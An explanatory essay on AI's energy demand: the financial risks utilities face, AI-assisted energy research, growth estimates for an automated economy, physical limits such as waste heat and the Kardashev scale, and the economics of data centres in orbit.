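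Some of his evidence is out of date. He argued in 2025 that AI's demand had barely shown up in national figures, but electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% worldwide that year. But forecasts are still very uncertain. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a study of Europe by Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos in which data centres add from 73 to 723 TWh of demand by 2050. A utility that planned for the top of that range could build ten times what it needs.

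Power plants also last longer than most customers' commitments to buy their power. Suppose a utility builds a 1 GW gas plant for $3 billion and spreads the cost evenly over 30 years. A data centre that signs up for 12 years, the longest commitment under Ohio's tariff, would cover at most $1.2 billion. If it then closed and nobody replaced it, the utility's other customers might have to pay the remaining $1.8 billion. Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance. An insurer would charge more for a doubtful project, which would alert the utility to the risk.

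Some surplus plants would still be useful. American companies built too many gas plants in the early 2000s, but many of them later replaced coal when gas became cheap. Surplus wind and solar power would be even more useful because it needs no fuel. Lovins expects weaker AI demand to let renewables replace fossil fuels sooner. If investors had taken the risk, they would bear the losses, and households could end up with cheap power.

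### AI as an inventor

AI might also improve energy technology by doing some of the research, but its best-known results so far are far from being used in a new power plant.

| Field | Result | What the researchers measured | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | DeepMind's system controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss tokamak (2022) | How closely the plasma kept the intended shape | A reactor that produces net electricity |
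| Fusion | A Princeton-led team's system avoided a plasma instability at a US tokamak (2024) | Warnings up to 300 milliseconds ahead | The same |
| Materials | DeepMind's GNoME predicted 380,000 stable crystals (2023) | Calculated stability | Proof that the crystals are useful and cheap to make |
| Batteries | Microsoft and a US laboratory narrowed 32 million candidates to a new electrolyte (2024) | A prototype that worked with up to 70% less lithium | Lifetime tests and factories |
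| Wind power | DeepMind forecast output 36 hours ahead (2019) | A rise of about 20% in the value of the power | Nothing, but it adds few kilowatt-hours |

Controlling the plasma is an obstacle to fusion power. A tokamak's plasma can become unstable within a fraction of a second, and an AI controller can respond faster than a person. But a power plant also needs walls that survive years of radiation, a supply of fuel and an affordable way to turn the heat into electricity, and better plasma control doesn't directly help with any of these.

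GNoME's results show that a predicted crystal may not be a useful material. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of its crystals, so at least some of the predictions were right. But two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. A battery material also has to survive thousands of charges, and a stability calculation can't show whether it will.

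AI adds to the usable supply most quickly when it improves equipment that already exists. In 2016, DeepMind cut the energy Google used for cooling its data centres by up to 40%. At an efficient site where cooling takes 7% of the electricity, that would free

0.40 × 7% = 2.8%

of the site's power. On the grid, the IEA estimated in 2025 that sensors and AI could free up to 175 GW of capacity in existing transmission lines, mainly by showing when cool or windy weather lets a line carry more than its fixed limit. That is potential, though, and the agency's 2026 report blames a lack of digital skills and data for the energy sector's slow progress. The same report estimates that AI could reduce energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points.

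AI can also increase the supply of fossil fuels. Lovins writes that one of AI's most valuable technical uses is finding and extracting oil and gas more cheaply. An AI that made drilling cheaper might help both geothermal and oil companies.

More capable AI could greatly speed up research, but research is only part of bringing a new energy technology into use. Suppose a new kind of battery takes 5 years to invent, 5 to test and 10 to manufacture at scale. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall from 20 years to 15.5. A much larger saving would require faster testing, permits and construction, which depend on laboratories, regulators and factories as well as ideas.

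### What would have happened without AI

Many of these energy projects began before AI companies urgently needed more power. Helion was founded in 2013, and Altman led a $500 million investment in it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The US government was already helping X-energy pay for its first reactors in 2020. Solar panels became cheap without AI. This record suggests that AI's demand has led to very little new energy technology, although some recent research may not be public yet.

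The best argument that AI makes a difference is that it provides buyers for the first expensive plants. In 2023, the American company NuScale cancelled what would have been the first small modular reactor plant in the United States. The expected price of its power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few of the small utilities in the project wanted to buy it. An AI company could have absorbed that increase. For a 1 GW data centre that uses 7.1 TWh a year, the extra $31 comes to

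7.1 million megawatt-hours × $31 ≈ $220 million

or 2.6% of its yearly cost. With such a customer, the plant might have gone ahead.

AI companies could therefore bring small reactors and advanced geothermal into use several years earlier, though they have not yet done so at any significant scale. Whether everyone else benefits depends on how far the price then falls. Suppose the first reactor of a design produces power at twice the price an ordinary utility will pay, and each doubling of production cuts the price by 10%. Halving the price would take about 100 reactors, or 30 GW at 300 MW each. The 45 GW of conditional agreements would be enough if they were all for one design. Split evenly among ten designs, they would cover 15 reactors of each and cut the price by only about a third.

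Even a 10% learning rate may be optimistic for nuclear power. In both the United States and France, large reactors became more expensive as the countries built more of them.

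## How far could energy supply grow before physics stops it?

People built those reactors, and the number of welders, electricians and engineers in a country limits how many power plants it can build at once. AI that controlled robots well enough to do this work would remove that limit, because factories can make more robots. The energy supply could then grow much faster, until materials, sunlight or ways to get rid of heat ran short.

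### Power plants that build power plants

The energy payback time of a solar panel is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into making it. If the owner of some panels uses all their output to make more, the number of panels doubles in

payback time × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × payback time

An economy that runs on these panels can't keep doubling faster than this, even if everything else it needs is free. A reader raised this point in a comment on *The industrial explosion*, an essay about how quickly automated factories could build copies of themselves.

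In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that robots and AI do all the work but production methods stay as they were in 2017. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. An automated economy could reinvest nearly all its output, which Binder calculates would double roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels.

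Energy is a major limit on economic growth in these estimates. In a more technical essay from the same series, *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder finds that an automated power sector built from today's solar panels would take 1.6 years to make up for the resources used to build it, far longer than any other industry he lists. But even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate of an economy with today's mix of fuels by only about 30%, because machine tools and steel would then be the slowest things to produce.

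These rates apply to an economy that already has plenty of robots. Binder expects that, from today's economy, the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years and the second another two.

| Case | Time for the supply to double |
|---|---|
| World electricity demand at its 2025 growth rate of 3% | 23 years |
| First doubling of electricity after AI can do all human work | About 4 years |
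| Second doubling | About 2 years |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels, 2017 methods | Nearly 2 years |
| Automated economy with fossil fuels, 2017 methods | About 1 year |
| Solar grid designed to copy itself quickly | 9 to 23 days at the very fastest |

In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. A note introducing a copy of the interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), objects that his work shows such growth is possible but offers very little on how likely it is. The objection is a good one, because the median American power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023. That is longer than Binder's first doubling would take, and robots would not shorten the wait unless the rules changed too.

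### A solar grid that lasts one year

The last row of the table comes from Binder's attempt to find the shortest possible payback time. Today's solar panels contain a lot of material that helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's version is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, with steel staples to hold it down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Averaged over day and night, a square metre generates about 40 watts and takes 4.08 million joules to make, so it pays back its energy in

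4.08 million joules ÷ 40 watts = 102,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 days

Batteries and a 1,000 km power line raise the payback time to about 10 days. The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and materials take time to process. With both included, the grid could double every 16 days at best, and the four designs Binder considers range from 9 to 23 days.

Nobody has built anything like this. The light-absorbing layers would have to survive a year outdoors, and researchers have tested a crucial battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Binder thinks that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could limit economic growth more than energy does. But even if his doubling times are too short by a factor of ten, the energy supply could still double in three to eight months. The energy needed to build solar power is therefore unlikely to stop an automated economy from growing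 quickly.

There would be enough material for solar supply to double several times. A solar grid of 18 TW, close to the world's present primary energy use, would need 16 million tonnes of copper, compared with known reserves of 980 million. Reserves of iodine and caesium would run out before the grid reached 100 TW, though seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs might not need caesium. Covering all the land on Earth with panels would supply about 6,000 TW and take more than three times the copper in all known deposits.

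Short-lived equipment makes the materials problem worse once growth stops, because the whole grid then needs rebuilding every year. Rebuilding takes only 10 days' worth of the grid's annual energy output. But a 1,000 TW grid contains about 880 million tonnes of copper, so without almost perfect recycling, the rebuilding would use up today's copper reserves in little more than a year.

### The Kardashev scale

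In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II the whole output of its star, and a Type III the output of its galaxy. Humanity uses 19 TW, which is about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon AI could push humanity up this scale. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that wants to put data centres in orbit, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Its mathematics is simple. If energy demand starts at D and grows at a constant rate *r*, it reaches a limit L after

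*t* = *k* ÷ *r*, where *k* = ln(L ÷ D)

The paper starts from the world's total energy use, 633 EJ a year. About 5.5 million EJ of sunlight reach Earth each year, 8,650 times as much, so *k*, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 9.1. At a continuous growth rate of 0.15 a year, which the paper takes from the recent growth of data centres, demand would equal all of that sunlight in 61 years.

When energy use grows exponentially, the time a resource lasts rises only with the logarithm of its size, so even huge resources run out quickly. The Sun's whole output is 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but at 15% growth a year, going from using all of that sunlight to using the Sun's whole output would take only 143 years. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. At the same 15%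 growth, it would be gone in 147 years.

| Limit | *k* at 15% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years at 15% growth, starting from data centres' own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 300 | 61 | 100 |
| Waste heat boils the planet | 10.0 | 330 | 67 | 106 |
| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 22.0 | 680 | 147 | 186 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 | 243 |
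| Growth requires expanding faster than light | 35.5 | 1,340 | 237 | 276 |

The last column corrects a mistake in the starting point. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy people use, but data centres used only 485 TWh in 2025, or about 1.75 EJ. Starting from there adds

ln(633 ÷ 1.75) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 39 years

to every date. The paper's own computer simulation handles this better, because it lets AI's energy use grow at 15% and everything else at 2%. In the simulation, deuterium runs out in 2200, about 175 years from now, which is closer to the corrected 186 years than to 147.

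A smaller problem with the boiling date is that the paper's value of *k* implies a starting temperature of about −18°C, the temperature at which Earth radiates heat into space. The surface averages about 15°C because greenhouse gases trap heat. If the surface warmed in proportion, *k* would fall to 9.3 and boiling would come about five years sooner. On either calculation, boiling the planet takes more power than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so solar panels on the ground could not supply enough, though fusion or power sent down from space could.

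### Would growth stay at 15%?

A continuous growth rate of 0.15 a year, or about 16% annually, is realistic for now, since data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025. But a century of growth at that rate would multiply their electricity use by 3.3 million. By comparison, the world's total energy use grew by about 2% a year between 1964 and 2024.

Nachtrieb and Smith mention several things that could slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware, and a shortage of human-written text for training by about 2032. They also expect companies to shift from training to inference, which takes less energy per task. That shift may not save much energy, because agents and video already use far more energy per task than simple text replies. Higher prices would also do little to slow growth at first, because electricity is only about 7% of the cost of a large American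 site.

A stronger limit is that data centres can grow by 15% a year only while they use a small share of the world's electricity. They use 1.7% now, so they can grow that fast even when the total supply grows by only 3% a year. In the paper's forecast, they use as much as everyone else combined by about 2050, though its own growth rates put this in the late 2050s. After that, AI could keep growing at 15% only if the world's electricity supply grew almost as fast. The supply has never grown that fast for long, but it could in Binder's automated economy.

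Slower growth would make these dates much later. Suppose data centres' energy use grows 15% a year for another 30 years while other energy use grows 2% a year, and all energy use then grows 3% a year. Demand would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 310 years instead of 100.

### A more useful waste-heat limit

Waste heat would seriously harm people long before it boiled the oceans. Nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, and a planet has to be warmer to give off more heat. A more useful waste-heat limit is therefore the rate of energy use that would cause dangerous warming.

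Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 121,000 TW. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins. If energy use adds 1% to the absorbed heat, or about 1,200 TW, the new temperature is

255 K × 1.01^(1/4) ≈ 255.6 K

so Earth warms by about 0.6°C. This is roughly 60 times as much energy as people use now.

The real warming would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. The extra 1%, or 1,200 TW, adds 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. At that rate, 1,200 TW of heat would warm it by about 1.8°C, roughly as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added so far will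 eventually cause by itself.

Waste heat from today's 19 TW of energy use warms Earth by only a few hundredths of a degree, even with these feedbacks. How soon it becomes a problem depends on how fast energy use grows.

| What grows | Time until it releases 1,200 TW |
|---|---|
| All energy use, at 2% a year | About 210 years |
| Data centres alone, at 15% a year | About 67 years |
| Electricity in Binder's automated economy | About 13 to 19 years after it starts growing |

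The bottom row uses Binder's four-year and two-year doublings, followed by a doubling every one to two years. It assumes that nobody slows the growth and that all the electricity adds heat. The 67 years for data centres happens to match the paper's original figure for when the planet would boil.

This limit leaves plenty of room for human needs. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose tenfold, to 190 TW, its heat would warm Earth by about 0.3°C. But if machines pushed energy use up to the limit, Earth's supply could not grow, and more energy for machines would mean less for people. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to price people out under those conditions.

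### Why solar power adds less heat than fusion

A fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel. If it uses a steam turbine that turns 40% of the heat into electricity, every unit of electricity comes with 1.5 units of waste heat. The electricity also turns into heat when someone uses it, which makes 2.5 units in total. A design that recovers electricity directly, as Helion hopes to do, could release less heat per unit of electricity.

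A solar panel on the ground uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat to the planet only if it is darker than whatever it covers:

added heat per unit of electricity = (share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency

Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 25% into electricity.

| Source of one unit of electricity | Heat added to Earth |
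|---|---|
| Fusion with a steam turbine | 2.5 units |
| Solar panels on pale desert that reflects 35% | 1 unit |
| Solar panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.4 units |
| Solar panels on a dark roof that reflects 10% | None |

On these assumptions, the 1,200 TW heat limit would allow about 480 TW of electricity from fusion, or about 3,000 TW from solar panels on grassland. At 40 watts per square metre, those panels would cover half of Earth's land, so people would run short of farmland long before they reached the heat limit.

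Solar power can't prevent waste heat from eventually limiting growth in energy use. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself. Panels on the ground can collect only the sunlight that reaches them, and almost all the energy collected in space and sent down to Earth would become additional heat.

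### Data centres in orbit

Computers could get around the waste-heat limit by using energy in space and sending only the results to Earth. Most of the heat a computer radiates in orbit misses the planet, even at an altitude of 700 km, where Earth fills more than a quarter of the sky. But the world's data centres now give off less than a twenty-thousandth of 1,200 TW, so waste heat is not yet a reason to move them. Companies are more interested in the sunlight in orbit and in avoiding local opposition.

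A satellite whose orbit follows the line between day and night can stay in sunlight almost all the time. Its panels receive about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average of about 200 at a good site on the ground. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* puts the advantage at eight times.

Cooling is harder than on Earth, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) presents radiative cooling as an advantage of orbit, but it is also the only kind available there. The heat a flat radiator gives off from both sides is

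2 × *e* × *σ* × *T*⁴ per square metre

where *e* is how well the surface radiates, *σ* is a physical constant and *T* is its temperature. With *e* at 0.9 and the radiator at 60°C, this is about 1,250 watts. SpaceX's satellites would average 175 kW each and use liquid radiators, according to Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. Each would need about 140 square metres of radiator and, at 25% efficiency, about 510 square metres of solar panels. At 20°C the radiator would have to be about 230 square metres. These figures ignore the heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun and Earth, but they suggest that cooling adds a lot of weight without making the satellites impossible.

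A satellite's weight matters because heavier satellites cost more to launch. Google thinks AI computing in space could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, compared with $1,500 to $2,900 now, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. If a satellite weighs 10 kg for every kilowatt it supplies, launching 1 GW would cost $15 billion to $29 billion at today's prices and $2 billion at Google's target. That $2 billion is about what the generators and turbines cost for a 1 GW site on the ground.

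*Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's plan, but electricity's small share of costs supports his doubts. A 1 GW site on the ground costs $8.5 billion a year. If an orbital version cost one and a half times as much, the extra $4.3 billion would be seven times the electricity bill it avoided. At a chip rental price of $2.50 an hour, the orbital site would bring in about $12.7 billion a year and roughly break even. If it cost three times as much as the ground site, it would lose money unless rental prices doubled.

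### SpaceX and Google in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data centre satellites, called Starmind. They would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The licence requires only one satellite by November 2033. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for orbits below 600 km, and nearly all the planned satellites would fly higher.

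SpaceX hopes to launch its first satellite for computing in orbit in the second half of 2027. Nvidia announced a computer for the satellites on 1 December (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). But SpaceX has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be commercially viable (Satellite Today, 2026).

On 1 October, Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its AI chips and about 1 kW of solar power, a millionth of what a 1 GW site needs. The satellite returned its first AI response later that month, according to *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026). Google describes the project as research and plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them.

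Rockets are the main limit on anything larger. SpaceX wants to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches a year. According to Canales, US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. At 100 tonnes per launch and 10 kg per kilowatt, those launches would add about 1.5 GW a year. By comparison, the IEA's forecast implies that data centres on the ground will add more than 10 GW of average demand a year until 2030.

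Starmind would also compete for rockets with SpaceX's internet service, Starlink. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that Starship can carry at most 60 of the next Starlink satellites, that each should last about five years, and that Musk eventually wants about 100,000 of them. Replacing them would take more than 330 launches a year, over twice the number now approved.

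In its application, SpaceX called Starmind a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026). Its million satellites would together supply 175 GW, about three times the average power draw of the world's data centres in 2025. The Sun's output is about two million billion times 175 GW.
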